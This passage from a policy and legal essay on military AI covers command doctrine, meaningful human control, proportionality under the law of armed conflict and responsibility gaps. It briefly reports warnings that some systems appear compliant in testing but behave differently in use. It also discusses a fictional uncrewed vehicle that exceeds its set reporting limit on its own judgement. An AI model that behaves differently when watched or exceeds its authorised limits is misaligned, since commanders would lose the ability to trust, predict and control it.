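However, Filler thinks commanders can delegate execution without approving every shot and still keep responsibility, if they exercise judgement earlier, when they set the system's limits and authorise its use. Refusing to use AI does not free a commander from blame either. If a tightly constrained system would cause less civilian harm than a slower human process, a commander who knowingly chooses the human process accepts avoidable deaths.

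The philosopher Thomas Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, considers a harder case, in which the commander cannot explain the advice and the advice may be better for that reason. In 2016 AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, played the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo estimated that a human had a one in 10,000 chance of playing its 37th move in the second game. The move baffled expert commentators. Fan Hui, the European champion, who was judging the match, at first thought it "just bad" and later called it very special. AlphaGo won that game and the series, four games to one.

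Simpson calls this property "unpredictable brilliance" and expects decision-support systems to show it too. Software might recommend sending a tank through a town where any trained officer would send infantry, because it has calculated that few enemy soldiers are in the streets and that moving fast will secure a crucial bridge. The commander may never see those calculations. The plan is foolish by accepted tactical principles, so the system's general record would then be the only reason to follow it.

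In Simpson's view, assessing that record is mainly the job of the institutions that tested and approved the system, so responsibility moves to them. A commander who uses the system as directed gets neither the blame if the plan fails nor the credit if it succeeds. Simpson also argues that commanders have a duty to comply with the system's advice if their military knows that the advice serves its objectives better and spares more of its own people and civilians. A patient may refuse a treatment that no doctor can explain because the risk is the patient's own, but a commander who refused better advice for the same reason would be risking other people's lives.

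Filler would not give commanders the authority to delegate to a system they do not understand, while Simpson would let the approving institution do most of the understanding. The Australian doctrine is somewhat easier to reconcile with Simpson than it first appears, because it treats accountability mostly as owning a problem and correcting it. A commander could be accountable in that sense without being to blame.

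Simpson's argument depends on the military knowing that the software's advice is better, and this is its weak point. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, played itself 4.9 million times under fixed rules, with a clear winner each time. A military has few wars to learn from, and Simpson accepts that an enemy will keep changing its methods. Someone must also choose what the software should optimise. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin of victory. In a campaign, the equivalent choice might be how many soldiers to risk for a bridge. Commanders can examine and change that setting even if they can't trace how it leads to the software's advice about the tank.

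### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control, the diplomats' standard, has many definitions. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) draw on two earlier surveys to identify four elements that these definitions share. Operators need enough training, and clear enough information from the system, to make informed decisions about its use. They also need a means of intervening and enough time to understand what is happening before they do. Designers must build and test the system so that it behaves predictably. A framework of accountability must cover the system from conception to retirement.

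Hepworth and colleagues object that the standard does not suit contested communications or fast decisions. A human who can intervene at any moment needs a continuous link to the machine, which an enemy can jam. Waiting for a human to understand and respond also removes much of the speed for which armed forces buy autonomous systems. Hepworth and colleagues think it paradoxical to field such a system and then restrict it enough for a person to supervise it.

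Both objections apply to the second element. Training, tested behaviour and accountability need no radio link, and become more important without one. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as a supervisory relationship with direct oversight and intervention, which makes it easier to criticise. Filler uses the same phrase for control that people exercise beforehand, through testing, legal review and limits on use. In Filler's sense, a drone that has lost its link could still be under meaningful human control.

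If humans cannot intervene, that could also be a reason not to send the machine. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* asks whether control is meaningful if someone supervises a fleet of drones but cannot intervene in real time. It argues that engineers should build systems for oversight and intervention as well as for speed. Hepworth and colleagues treat the loss of the link as a given and look for a standard that still applies without it. The better response depends on the task. An armed force can hardly do without missile defence, but it could often postpone a search for people to attack.

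Hepworth and colleagues report that the UN's group of experts on autonomous weapons now refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues propose an alternative, meaningful human command, under which a machine acts autonomously within a human commander's stated intent and limits. The commander decides what the mission is for and how much risk to accept, and the machine determines how to carry it out. The machine may also divide the mission into parts and assign them to other machines.

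Kate Devitt had introduced the term three years earlier with a different meaning. Her *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) models the command of autonomous systems on advance care directives, in which patients set out the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Before an operation, a commander would work through likely situations in simulation and then write an "advance control directive". Engineers would slow down fast systems, such as cyber defences, so that the commander could follow each decision, and speed up slow ones, such as undersea surveillance craft, so that the commander did not lose concentration. Commanders would need to know how the machine reasons and what makes it stop, and to be comfortable with probabilities. They could not be responsible for a directive they signed if their staff had given them only selected facts.

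Devitt's machine cannot deviate from the set of actions that people have authorised, which in Australian terms puts it nearer to prescriptive command, whereas Hepworth's machine has a purpose and can improvise. Devitt acknowledges the weakness of the medical model, citing extensive evidence that care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter because illness takes turns that nobody foresaw. War also takes unforeseen turns. Devitt's answer, which is more believable for being modest, is that people can limit a machine to the few functions they are able to plan for.

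Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their more ambitious version with a fictional story. A soldier is badly wounded, and enemy air defences rule out evacuation by air. The commander gives spoken orders to an uncrewed ground vehicle, chooses a partly concealed route from the three it offers, and tells it to send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's message fails to get through, but the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through and approves, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

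The authors then use the story to reassess which principles of mission command a machine can meet. Robert Bunker, an adjunct professor at the US Army War College, had assessed this earlier in a 2020 paper for the Association of the US Army. He stressed that machines have no morals or emotions and do not understand honour or self-sacrifice.

| Can a machine meet this principle? | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
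|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

The story gives this argument little support. The vehicle that understands intent is fictional, so its success is no evidence that real vehicles would understand intent. The paper also cites recent advances in AI, and it acknowledges that nobody has yet defined or measured a machine's understanding of its human partners.

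Risk acceptance looks like the most doubtful "yes", although both assessments agree on it. Hepworth and colleagues note that machines quantify risk well, but in the Australian doctrine risk acceptance means a commander's willingness to let subordinates act and to live with their mistakes. The doctrine also tells commanders to ask who owns each risk. The vehicle cannot own the risk that the soldier will die on the way to hospital, although it can calculate the probability.

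The paper treats the detour as disciplined initiative, which is surely right for an evacuation. But if the vehicle were armed and the 5 per cent limit marked the edge of the area in which it may attack, it would be dangerous for the machine to relax that limit to serve the commander's wider purpose when a target lay just beyond it. Meaningful human command therefore needs a rule about which limits a machine may relax when it loses contact and which it must never cross. With that rule, the part of the scheme that governs the use of weapons would look much more like Devitt's.

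### Whether a machine can grasp intent

Under mission command, subordinates show that they understand the mission by giving a "backbrief", in which they explain it and their plan in their own words. Language models can give a fluent backbrief. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) describes software agents that can combine a fragmentary drone observation, a partly redacted intelligence report and a transcript of the commander's spoken intent, and that set their own sub-goals and reorder them as the situation changes.

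Because operation orders follow a standard format, *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) treats finding the higher commander's intent as a matter of text analysis. By contrast, it describes inferred tasks, which the mission requires but the order never mentions, as ones that commanders identify by their own judgement. These tasks are the main reason for having a statement of intent.

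Tests can measure more than fluency. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) proposes that a language model understands a user's intent if it responds identically to requests that differ in wording but share a purpose, and differently when the purpose changes. The paper concedes that this standard may be too strict. In the bridge example, a tester would reword the order in a dozen ways and check that the plan stayed the same, then change the purpose and check that the plan for the demolition charges changed too.

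Someone with technocentric views could reasonably ask only for a good score on many such tests. According to Air University's *Mission Command* reading list, Dalrymple argued in a 2024 thesis that AI lacks human reasoning and so puts disciplined initiative at risk. This argument is not very persuasive by itself, because a commander needs subordinates to act correctly on the intent and would not much mind if they reached the right action in an unfamiliar way.

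The more serious difficulty is that mission command is meant for situations nobody prepared for, which tests therefore leave out. Commanders cannot test lieutenants on those situations either, but they can extrapolate from years of shared training and from the lieutenant being a person much like themselves. They have less basis for extrapolating from a machine's record, and Project Ploughshares warns that some systems appear compliant during testing and then behave differently in use. Machines can now interpret many orders, and the doctrinal argument fails if it depends on denying this. It still supports keeping the use of machines close to the conditions in which people have tested them.

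### Delegating to something that cannot answer for its actions

When a commander delegates to a captain, the commander stays accountable and the captain becomes accountable too, whereas delegating to a machine makes no one else accountable. Filler cites US Navy practice, under which a ship's captain may lose command over a negligent collision that happened while the captain was asleep. The principle extends readily to machines, since the captain's absence is no excuse. But in the Navy's case an officer was on watch, and that officer's career and conscience were also at stake. If software kept watch instead, the captain would be the only person on board accountable for the collision.

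Accountability has several uses, and delegating to machines removes only some of them. The Australians think most errors come from misunderstood expectations or a gap between what a commander expects and what a unit can do, and that punishment cannot fix these. Engineers can close such gaps in software, sometimes more reliably than a commander can in people. But they cannot reproduce the effect on a subordinate of knowing beforehand that they will have to explain their actions.

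Hepworth and colleagues address the problem with team-based controls that ensure accountability "at the gestalt level of a military unit". This is hard to reconcile with the Australian doctrine they want to extend, which gives the authority to command to "an individual, not an institution or group". If a unit is accountable as a whole, our colonel could blame the network again. They also say elsewhere that humans keep authority and accountability throughout, and their case would be stronger if it relied on that and specified which human is accountable.

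It seems more accurate to say that an officer commands people and uses machines, however sophisticated the instructions. The wording affects how officers treat mistakes. Under mission command, commanders should forgive mistakes that subordinates make in good faith, because otherwise nobody would take the initiative. A machine has no good faith, so an officer who forgave its errors would be excusing whoever set its limits, who might well be the same officer.

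### Chinese writing on "intelligentised" warfare

An argument based on mission command may carry less weight where armed forces command differently. The Chinese military uses the term "intelligentised" warfare for war in which AI is central to both fighting and command. Filler, citing work that includes Elsa Kania's 2017 study *Battlefield Singularity*, links China to an effort to use AI and data fusion to make decisions faster than humans can react.

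Such speed could make prescriptive command more attractive. The Australians' main complaint is that it is slow, since reports must travel up to the commander and orders back down. If software could process the reports and issue detailed orders in seconds, subordinates would have less need to interpret anything. Commanders in Canberra or Washington would be as tempted by this as those in Beijing. Commanding this way would also leave the force very exposed to jamming, which is one of the reasons for having mission command.

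China's diplomatic statements sound more anthropocentric. Filler reports that a Chinese paper submitted under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons affirms that responsibility for military AI must remain with humans, and sees this as a sign that rival strategic cultures agree. The agreement may be limited, because a government can insist that humans answer for an attack while leaving open whether a human chooses the target, a position Koch takes in Germany.

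Hepworth and colleagues are more sceptical, noting that China supported a legal ban on autonomous weapons in 2018 but based it on technologically and logically implausible criteria. One criterion in China's paper that year was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so the ban would have left almost every real system untouched, including those that choose their own targets.

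## Does the law of armed conflict require a human decision-maker?

A government can rewrite its command doctrine, but it cannot release itself from international humanitarian law. People who want to keep judgement with humans would therefore have a much stronger case if the law required it. The main treaties do not state that a human must choose each target, so they have to infer the requirement from more general rules. The argument runs roughly as follows:

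1. People, not machines, owe the duties that govern an attack.
2. To carry out those duties, somebody must evaluate the particular situation, above all when weighing civilian harm against military advantage.
3. Nobody can hand that evaluation over to a machine.
4. So a human must make it for every attack.

Almost everyone agrees that the duties under the law of armed conflict belong to people. The United States accepts this as firmly as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that states have mandated to protect victims of war. They disagree about how far ahead of an attack a person may evaluate it, and how much the person must know about it at that time. Existing law seems to require a human assessment, but it is much less clear that a human must pick the target.

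### The people who owe the duties

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I contains the rules on precautions. Its main list of duties, which includes refraining from a disproportionate attack, falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The United States has never ratified the Protocol, but it treats proportionality and feasible precautions as binding on its forces.

The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019), which first set out its "human-centred approach", argues that humans comply with the law and answer for violations, so combatants cannot transfer their responsibility for legal judgements to a machine or an algorithm. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) states more explicitly that humans must determine the lawfulness of the attacks they plan, decide upon or execute, although machines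 may carry out "certain technical tasks". In November, the ICRC's president told the UN Security Council that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*).

The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, its official account of the law, similarly says that the rules on distinction and proportionality impose obligations on persons, because an inanimate object cannot have an obligation. But the manual concludes from this that a weapon does not need to be able to make legal judgements. A person who uses a weapon that selects its own targets must judge whether using it would cause excessive harm, and must not use it if it would.

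The legal status of machines cannot settle the dispute. Khachatryan points out in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability* that algorithms have no legal personality. But a commander could be responsible for a weapon's choice of target without having made that choice, much as Koch argues.

Article 57 does not specify who owes some of its duties, including the duties to take "constant care" to spare civilians and to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the attack would be unlawful. Ian Henderson, who wrote a book on the law of targeting, suggests that anyone in effective control of the attack owes the duty to cancel it. When a drone has lost its radio link, there may be nobody in effective control of its attack.

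It seems that commanders should not make the duty impossible to carry out unless they have good reason. One could argue instead that the duty lapses when nobody can carry it out, but then an armed force could escape it by choosing weapons it cannot recall. Gunners cannot recall an artillery shell either, and nobody thinks that makes artillery unlawful. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two, while some drones can search for hours, during which a street may fill with people.

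### Why the rules call for evaluation

Proportionality is the hardest of these duties to reduce to instructions. The legal scholar Yoram Dinstein compared military advantage and civilian casualties to apples and oranges (cited in Vestner, 2024, *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*). Under the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, commanders have a fairly broad margin of judgement and should use common sense and good faith. Lawyers then ask what a reasonable military commander would have concluded from the information available at the time.

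The American manual largely agrees. In a passage Vestner quotes, it says this decision "does not necessarily lend itself to quantitative analysis", since commanders must often weigh things that differ in kind. The words "necessarily" and "often" allow for some quantitative analysis. If two bombs would destroy the same bridge equally well and one would kill fewer civilians, choosing between them doesn't require weighing things that differ in kind.

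Verification and the choice of weapons also depend on context, but differently. A commander needs facts to find out whether a warehouse contains shells, but must also make a value judgement to decide how many deaths its destruction would justify. The claim that nobody can delegate such evaluations to a machine is far more plausible for the second task than for the first.

### A strike on an ammunition store

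Suppose a commander wants to bomb a warehouse on the edge of a town. The warehouse stores ammunition for guns that are shelling friendly troops. Software estimates that a strike at noon would kill four civilians.

The estimate of deaths is a prediction based on how many people are usually nearby at noon, how strong the walls are and how far blast and fragments would travel. Better data could improve it, and investigators could later compare it with the actual number of deaths. The military side of the comparison also includes predictions, such as how long the guns would be short of shells.

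But the commander must also decide how much a three-day pause in the shelling is worth to the operation, and whether four deaths would be excessive relative to that benefit. These are value judgements that data on blast effects can't settle, so two competent commanders could agree on every prediction and still disagree about whether to attack.

| What the commander needs to know or decide | Type of question | Covered by the estimate of four? |
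|---|---|---|
| How many people will be near the warehouse at noon? | Prediction | Yes |
| How far will the bomb's blast reach? | Prediction | Yes |
| Will the stored shells explode as well? | Prediction | Often not |
| How many people will be injured or lose their homes? | Prediction | No |
| How long will the guns be short of shells? | Prediction | No |
| How much is that pause worth? | Valuation | No |
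| Are four deaths excessive in return? | Valuation | No |

An estimate of four expected deaths can also describe very different risks. It might mean that a family of four lives next door and will almost certainly die, or that there is a 10 per cent chance that the stored shells explode and kill 40 people in a block of flats (0.1 × 40 = 4). The Protocol prohibits attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, but does not specify whether commanders should use the average, the most likely outcome or something nearer the worst case.

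The count also depends on a legal classification that someone made before running the software. Lawyers disagree about when a civilian who drives ammunition to the front is taking a direct part in hostilities. If the software classes the drivers at the warehouse as fighters, it leaves them out of the count.

The figure also describes only one plan. Suppose dropping the same bomb at 3 a.m. would probably kill one person, and the delay would not disadvantage the commander. Article 57 would then require the commander to wait, and the noon strike would be unlawful even if four deaths were not excessive. A program that only labelled the noon strike "proportionate" would not have shown this.

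Programmers can write valuations into software. Vestner describes a model by Tomasz Zurek and colleagues that gives numerical weights to civilian harm and military advantage and takes account of probabilities. Suppose such a model is applied to the warehouse, with a weight of 1 for each civilian death, a weight of 10 for destroying the store, and a 70 per cent chance that the bomb succeeds. The expected harm is 4 and the expected advantage is 7, so a simple comparison would permit the attack. If the weight of each death is raised to 2 and every prediction stays the same, the expected harm is 8 and the comparison would forbid the attack.

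(Even that comparison is cruder than the law. Many lawyers take "excessive" to mean a significant imbalance, so harm does not become excessive the moment it passes 7.)

A person therefore has to decide how to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, even if a machine then applies that valuation. If engineers and officials set the weights a year before an attack, they make most of the judgement without knowing anything about the particular town or battle. This is a better objection to automated proportionality assessments than the claim that computers cannot do the calculation.

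The ICRC does not object to the estimate itself, and its submission notes that commanders in some countries already use computerised casualty estimates as one source of information among several. But it rules out letting the output replace the legal determination. If the commander approved the strike solely because of the software's output, without considering the other information reasonably available, the commander would be what the ICRC calls a "human rubber stamp".

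### Making the evaluation in advance

Several governments hold that a person can fulfil these duties when deploying a weapon. The American manual takes this view, and in 2023 the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea submitted draft articles with a similar approach to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Under the draft articles, a force applying proportionality would consider, among other things, whether civilians will be in the area while the weapon operates and how well it performs in targeting. The legal scholar Tim McFarland similarly argues that commanders may use autonomous weapons if they understand well enough how the weapons behave where civilians are at risk.

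Ship defences already rely on evaluations made in advance. A naval officer considers the risk to airliners before switching a Phalanx gun to automatic, and Article 57 sets no maximum interval between that evaluation and the shot.

The officer can know less as the interval gets longer and the area gets larger. Suppose our commander cannot find the warehouse and instead sends a drone to search 100 square kilometres for six hours and attack up to five ammunition trucks. Earlier operations suggest an average of one civilian death for every two trucks. That average may be acceptable, but one of the trucks could stop outside a crowded school, and the drone might carry out an attack that someone watching would call off.

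Whether the commander has complied with the law depends partly on whether we treat the launch as one attack or the strike on each truck as a separate attack. Lawyers have not settled how close in time the assessment must be to the attack. Britain co-sponsored the draft articles, but it has listed the effect of autonomy on proportionality assessments as needing clarification.

The ICRC says users must be able to predict a weapon's effects with reasonable certainty and limit them. If a system is so opaque that its user cannot understand, predict or explain what it does, the ICRC considers it indiscriminate by nature. In a working paper for the Geneva talks in August 2026, the ICRC (2026) links the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks to a proposed ban on using weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. Even with predictable weapons that attack only objects, it worries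 that users will know too little about the eventual target and the people around it. It would therefore limit how long and over what area such weapons operate and how many times they may attack, and keep them away from civilians.

The American manual says the duty to take precautions may be heavier for someone using a more autonomous weapon, and may include similar measures, such as monitoring the weapon or having it deactivate itself after a set period. The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. Both would allow the ship's gun, and both give reasons to reject a six-hour search of a busy town. They differ on whether to write the limits into a treaty or leave them to commanders and national policy.

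The ICRC's call for new rules slightly weakens the case that existing law already requires a human to choose each target. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) aims both to clarify how present law applies and to contribute to discussions on new rules. The ICRC says those rules would clarify and strengthen existing protections, but it gives an ethical argument as well as a legal one for its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC would hardly need the ethical argument if present law plainly prohibited such weapons.

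### Whether the law is neutral about means

Eric Jensen, an American law professor, argues that there is no legal basis for limiting weapons merely because they use machine learning. He notes that states do not agree that the law requires a human decision in selecting and engaging targets. On this view, the law prohibits certain attacks whatever the means, and holds the rest to the standard of a reasonable commander, who might well rely on a thoroughly tested machine.

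Taylor Woodcock, a legal researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues that it is a mistake to ask whether machines would "comply better" than people, because the question treats international humanitarian law as if it were concerned only with effects. Woodcock says an open standard such as "excessive" requires a certain quality of reasoning from whoever applies it, and thinks machine-learning systems are unfit to make recommendations on proportionality for three reasons. They rely on correlations in earlier data, while the law requires a fresh look at each case. They can process only what someone has quantified. And they have no experience of mortality from which to understand the value of a life. The "reasonable commander" is also a product of training and experience shared within armed forces, so programmers cannot simply write down the limits of reasonableness.

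Both sides can find some support in the Protocol. Article 51 defines a disproportionate attack by the harm expected and the advantage anticipated, without mentioning how the decision was made. Article 57 adds duties about how the decision is made. If the commander ordered the strike on the warehouse after tossing a coin, and the strike happened to be proportionate, it would arguably satisfy the proportionality rule in Article 51, but the commander would have breached Article 57 by verifying nothing.

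So the law has some bearing on how people decide. But a commander could meet many of the duties in Article 57 by relying on good software, just as commanders rely on intelligence officers whose sources they never see. Woodcock's argument is convincing against software that declares an attack proportionate, but less so against software that counts the people in a building, where Woodcock's concern is mainly that the count may be biased, unreliable or impossible to check.

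The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 aims to minimise "unintended engagements", which include using force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target, and causing unacceptable levels of collateral damage. Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, objects that IHL prohibits indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks outright, so a policy of minimising them weakens the rule. Kgomosotho also argues that a mistake can excuse an attacker only if a reasonable commander could have made the same one in good faith, after taking every feasible precaution. On this view, a machine's error is not a mistake in the legal sense, because a machine has no good faith and cannot reconsider the situation as a person would.

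The first complaint goes too far. Soldiers sometimes mistake a bus for an army truck despite making every reasonable check, and that mistake alone does not make the attack indiscriminate. A directive that reduces such errors does not legalise any that are unlawful.

The argument about mistakes is better. Since investigators cannot ask whether software acted in good faith, they have to ask whether the commander was reasonable to trust it, given the test results and the conditions in the town. That is still a test of human conduct, as Kgomosotho wants, but it applies to the decision to use the system, which is where the American reading puts the duty. Critics of delegation also interpret the law differently from one another. Kgomosotho describes IHL as "effects-based" and criticises the word "unintended" for shifting attention from effects to intent, while Woodcock's case depends on IHL being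 more than effects-based.

### Whether precautions can favour a machine

The duty to take feasible precautions can also support using AI. If software finds civilians more reliably than the staff do, a commander who does not use it may not have done everything feasible to verify the target. The United States argued more broadly in a 2018 paper to the Geneva talks that autonomy could reduce civilian harm, including through better identification of targets and munitions that deactivate themselves.

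The ICRC accepts much of this for decision-support systems. It says in its submission that careful use could give commanders quicker and fuller analysis and help them choose the weapon that does least harm. It also urges armed forces to build tools specifically to protect civilians, such as tools that track where civilians are or recognise the emblems that mark protected people and buildings.

At the warehouse, software might detect from several days of drone footage that 20 people sleep in a basement next door. Once the commander has that information, ignoring it would be very hard to justify. But what is feasible depends on a force's resources and circumstances, so an army does not break the law merely because a richer one has better software. The software must also be reliable in the war being fought. The ICRC warns that training data can quickly lose its value once fighting starts, because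 each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other.

The argument could extend to autonomous weapons. If trials in realistic conditions showed that a missile's own sensors hit the wrong vehicle less often than a pilot did, the duty to minimise civilian harm would favour the missile. The sensors would still not determine how many civilian deaths were acceptable to destroy the right vehicle. Article 57 may therefore oblige a commander to use a machine to establish the facts, while leaving the commander to decide whether those facts justify an attack.

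Better prediction can also add to what commanders must take into account. Geairon (2026), in *Deciding under algorithms*, argues that decision-support systems leave the rules on attack as they are but change what decision-makers can anticipate, compare and justify beforehand. If a model predicts that a strike will wreck a pumping station, the resulting water shortage is foreseeable and belongs in the assessment. But staff may come to treat the model's output as everything they could have foreseen. If the pumping station is missing from the data, they may regard the shortage as bad luck, even though a call to a water engineer would have warned them.

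### From evaluation to measurement

Tobias Vestner, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, goes further and argues that the use of AI is changing the law of targeting itself. In the first part of this process, which Vestner calls "mechanisation", targeting comes to depend on data and code. "Objectivisation" follows, because armed forces must turn vague legal terms into numbers before software can use them. A standard of statistical certainty is then likely to replace that of a reasonable commander acting in good faith. Vestner expects commanders to also use these numbers in decisions they make without AI, because using the same definitions everywhere is simpler for an organisation.

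The Protocol requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but it does not define how much doubt is enough. Software needs a threshold, and Vestner suggests that a force might require 80 per cent certainty that the person is not a civilian. Vestner treats other legal terms in the same way. Software cannot observe whether a civilian means to help one side in the fighting, so it would infer this from behaviour, as the United States did in "signature strikes" on unidentified people whose activities fitted a profile. A precaution might count as unfeasible if it had less than a 20 per cent chance of preventing civilian harm and would seriously hamper the operation.

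These figures are only illustrations, but they show how much depends on the threshold. If the software's confidence is accurate, a force that attacked people at exactly 80 per cent certainty would attack the wrong person one time in five. Vestner puts the lowest possible threshold at 50 per cent, because below that the uncertainty would exceed the certainty. But a force that attacked at 51 per cent could hardly claim to presume that people are civilians. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide how many wrongful deaths to accept for each correct attack, so a different person makes the value judgement, at an earlier stage.

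Vestner is fairly relaxed about this, because states would have to spell out how they apply vague rules, allies might agree on common standards, and targeting need not become less humane. One advantage of a number is that people can inspect it. A lawyer can argue that a threshold of 80 per cent should be 95, but would find it hard to challenge an officer's intuition in the same way. This benefit depends on states disclosing their thresholds, however, and Vestner recognises that they may prefer to keep their flexibility.

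Woodcock is more worried, partly because software can shape legal reasoning even when it only supplies information. It determines which facts reach the commander, and an opaque system makes it hard to notice what is missing. These systems have received less legal attention than autonomous weapons, but the Asser Institute (2026) reports growing recognition at UN exchanges, in which Woodcock took part, that they raise urgent questions of their own.

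Other critics write about "datafication", the growing reliance on turning complex matters into data that computers can process. Markus Gunneflo and Gregor Noll argue that datafication presents an attack as an optimisation problem, in which planners minimise civilian deaths and maximise military advantage. The danger is that planners will start from the number of deaths they may cause and forget that they must first try to avoid causing any.

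The obvious reply is that armed forces relied on numbers long before they had machine learning. In Vietnam, the American military scored how far it had pacified each hamlet, using inputs that were often subjective and sometimes manipulated. Its later method for estimating collateral damage has five levels and draws on test data, past strikes and modelling. American forces also used "non-combatant casualty cut-off values", which set how many expected civilian deaths a commander could accept without asking a higher authority. Our commander could have approved the warehouse strike under a cut-off of five, but would have had to refer it to a higher authority under a cut-off of three.

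Geoffrey Corn, an American expert on the law of war, explains that the cut-offs were meant to trigger review by a senior officer, not to measure what was proportionate. Critics answer that a number influences people whatever its official purpose. An officer who sees an estimate of four and a limit of five may well feel that the strike is routine. By 2018 the Pentagon had dropped the cut-offs from its doctrine, reportedly because they were ineffective.

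This history shows that AI did not create the habit of measurement, and that an armed force can give up a bad measure. It offers less reassurance about the future, because officers could in principle work through the older methods and question each assumption, whereas nobody may be able to explain how a machine-learning model reached its figure. Software also nominates targets faster, which leaves less time to question each estimate. For this reason, the ICRC suggested in its 2019 paper that designers might have to build systems that inform decisions at "human speed".

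Vestner's examples are mostly of tools that could change how armed forces apply the law, which is different from changing the law itself. They do not include a court that has replaced the "reasonable commander" standard with a percentage. Kgomosotho stresses that states change their obligations by agreeing to a treaty or through widespread and consistent practice that they accept as law. A default setting in a contractor's software is neither a treaty nor that kind of practice. But disputed practices can continue for a long time, and Kgomosotho notes that states still argue about the legal vocabulary of the drone campaigns more than 20 years on.

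An official who sets a threshold of 80 per cent for a whole army may be making the most important judgement in thousands of attacks. Article 57 places its duties on those who plan or decide upon "an attack", and it is doubtful whether this covers someone who never planned a particular one. Armed forces could reduce the problem by requiring the commander of each operation to review the threshold and either adopt or change it.

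## Moral arguments: responsibility, dignity and the power to refrain

If an official sets a threshold of 80 per cent for a whole army and the software picks out the wrong man, who is then killed, the official may have broken no law. Many philosophers think something is still badly wrong if nobody can answer for his death, and some would object even if the software had picked out the right man. Their arguments for keeping judgement with humans don't depend on how lawyers read the treaties and, if sound, apply even to machines that make fewer mistakes than people.

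### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named the best-known of these problems in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does. Matthias argued that this stops being fair once machines learn from experience, because their makers and operators can no longer predict, even in principle, how the machines will behave. Society could give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that our usual ideas of responsibility will not cover some of the harm these machines do.

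Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, applied the problem to weapons in 2007. Sparrow imagined an autonomous weapon doing something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it, and argued roughly as follows:

1. Killing in war is acceptable only if someone can take responsibility for wrongful deaths.
2. The programmers could not foresee this particular attack, and may have warned that the weapon would sometimes choose badly.
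3. The commander sent the weapon into battle but did not control what it chose to attack.
4. The weapon cannot suffer, so it makes no sense to punish it.
5. So nobody can take responsibility, and armed forces should not use such weapons.

Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control each killing, but whom we cannot fully blame either.

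The usual reply is that a chain of human decisions always leads to the attack, since people bought, trained, approved and launched the weapon. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, endorses the point, often made by critics of the gap, that even very independent computer systems are products of human behaviour, institutions and decisions. Premise 3 then looks weak. If commanders know roughly what a weapon will do, they can answer for it in the ordinary way. If they don't know, launching it is reckless, and its unpredictability makes them more blameworthy.

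There is also a case in the middle. Suppose a drone attacks the wrong vehicle once in every 1,000 attacks, and a commander uses it only in the conditions in which engineers tested it. Over 3,000 attacks, the force should expect about three such errors. Investigators can trace each error to the engineers, testers and commander who contributed to it, but may find that none of them did anything wrong.

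Pacholska shows that this can happen without any autonomous weapon. In an invented case, villagers flee an attack at night and approach a military base, carrying machetes for protection. The base's defence system flags them as a threat. They ignore the warnings, human sentries confirm that they look hostile, and the commander authorises fire. Pacholska argues that if the commander took every feasible precaution, this was an honest and reasonable mistake and nobody violated IHL. (Some scholars disagree, holding that even an honest mistake breaks the rule against attacking civilians.) It makes no legal difference whether the false information came from software or from the sentries. On Pacholska's reading, a responsibility gap exists but predates AI.

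This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that AI introduced blameless killing, but it doesn't show that AI leaves the gap the same size. Investigators can ask a sentry how carefully he looked. As well-tested software takes over more of sentries' work, more wrongful deaths may result from expected errors that no particular person made.

### Two attacks in 2026

Real cases are messier, partly because many people often share the fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to work out who is responsible when something goes wrong.

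On 28 February 2026, in the opening hours of the American and Israeli operation against Iran, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026), an American inquiry found that the school was still on file as part of a neighbouring military compound, although the two had been separate for years. Officials blamed old data rather than the technology. Bloomberg later reported, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026), that the Pentagon had found outdated intelligence, late updates to satellite images and too much trust in AI.

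Everyone in that chain can say that somebody else should have caught the error. But anyone could have predicted that a target list would go out of date, so this is not the kind of responsibility gap Matthias described. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the strike was probably a war crime, because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The remaining difficulty is matching the failures to people, which outsiders can't do without the evidence. In July, members of Congress were still demanding that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

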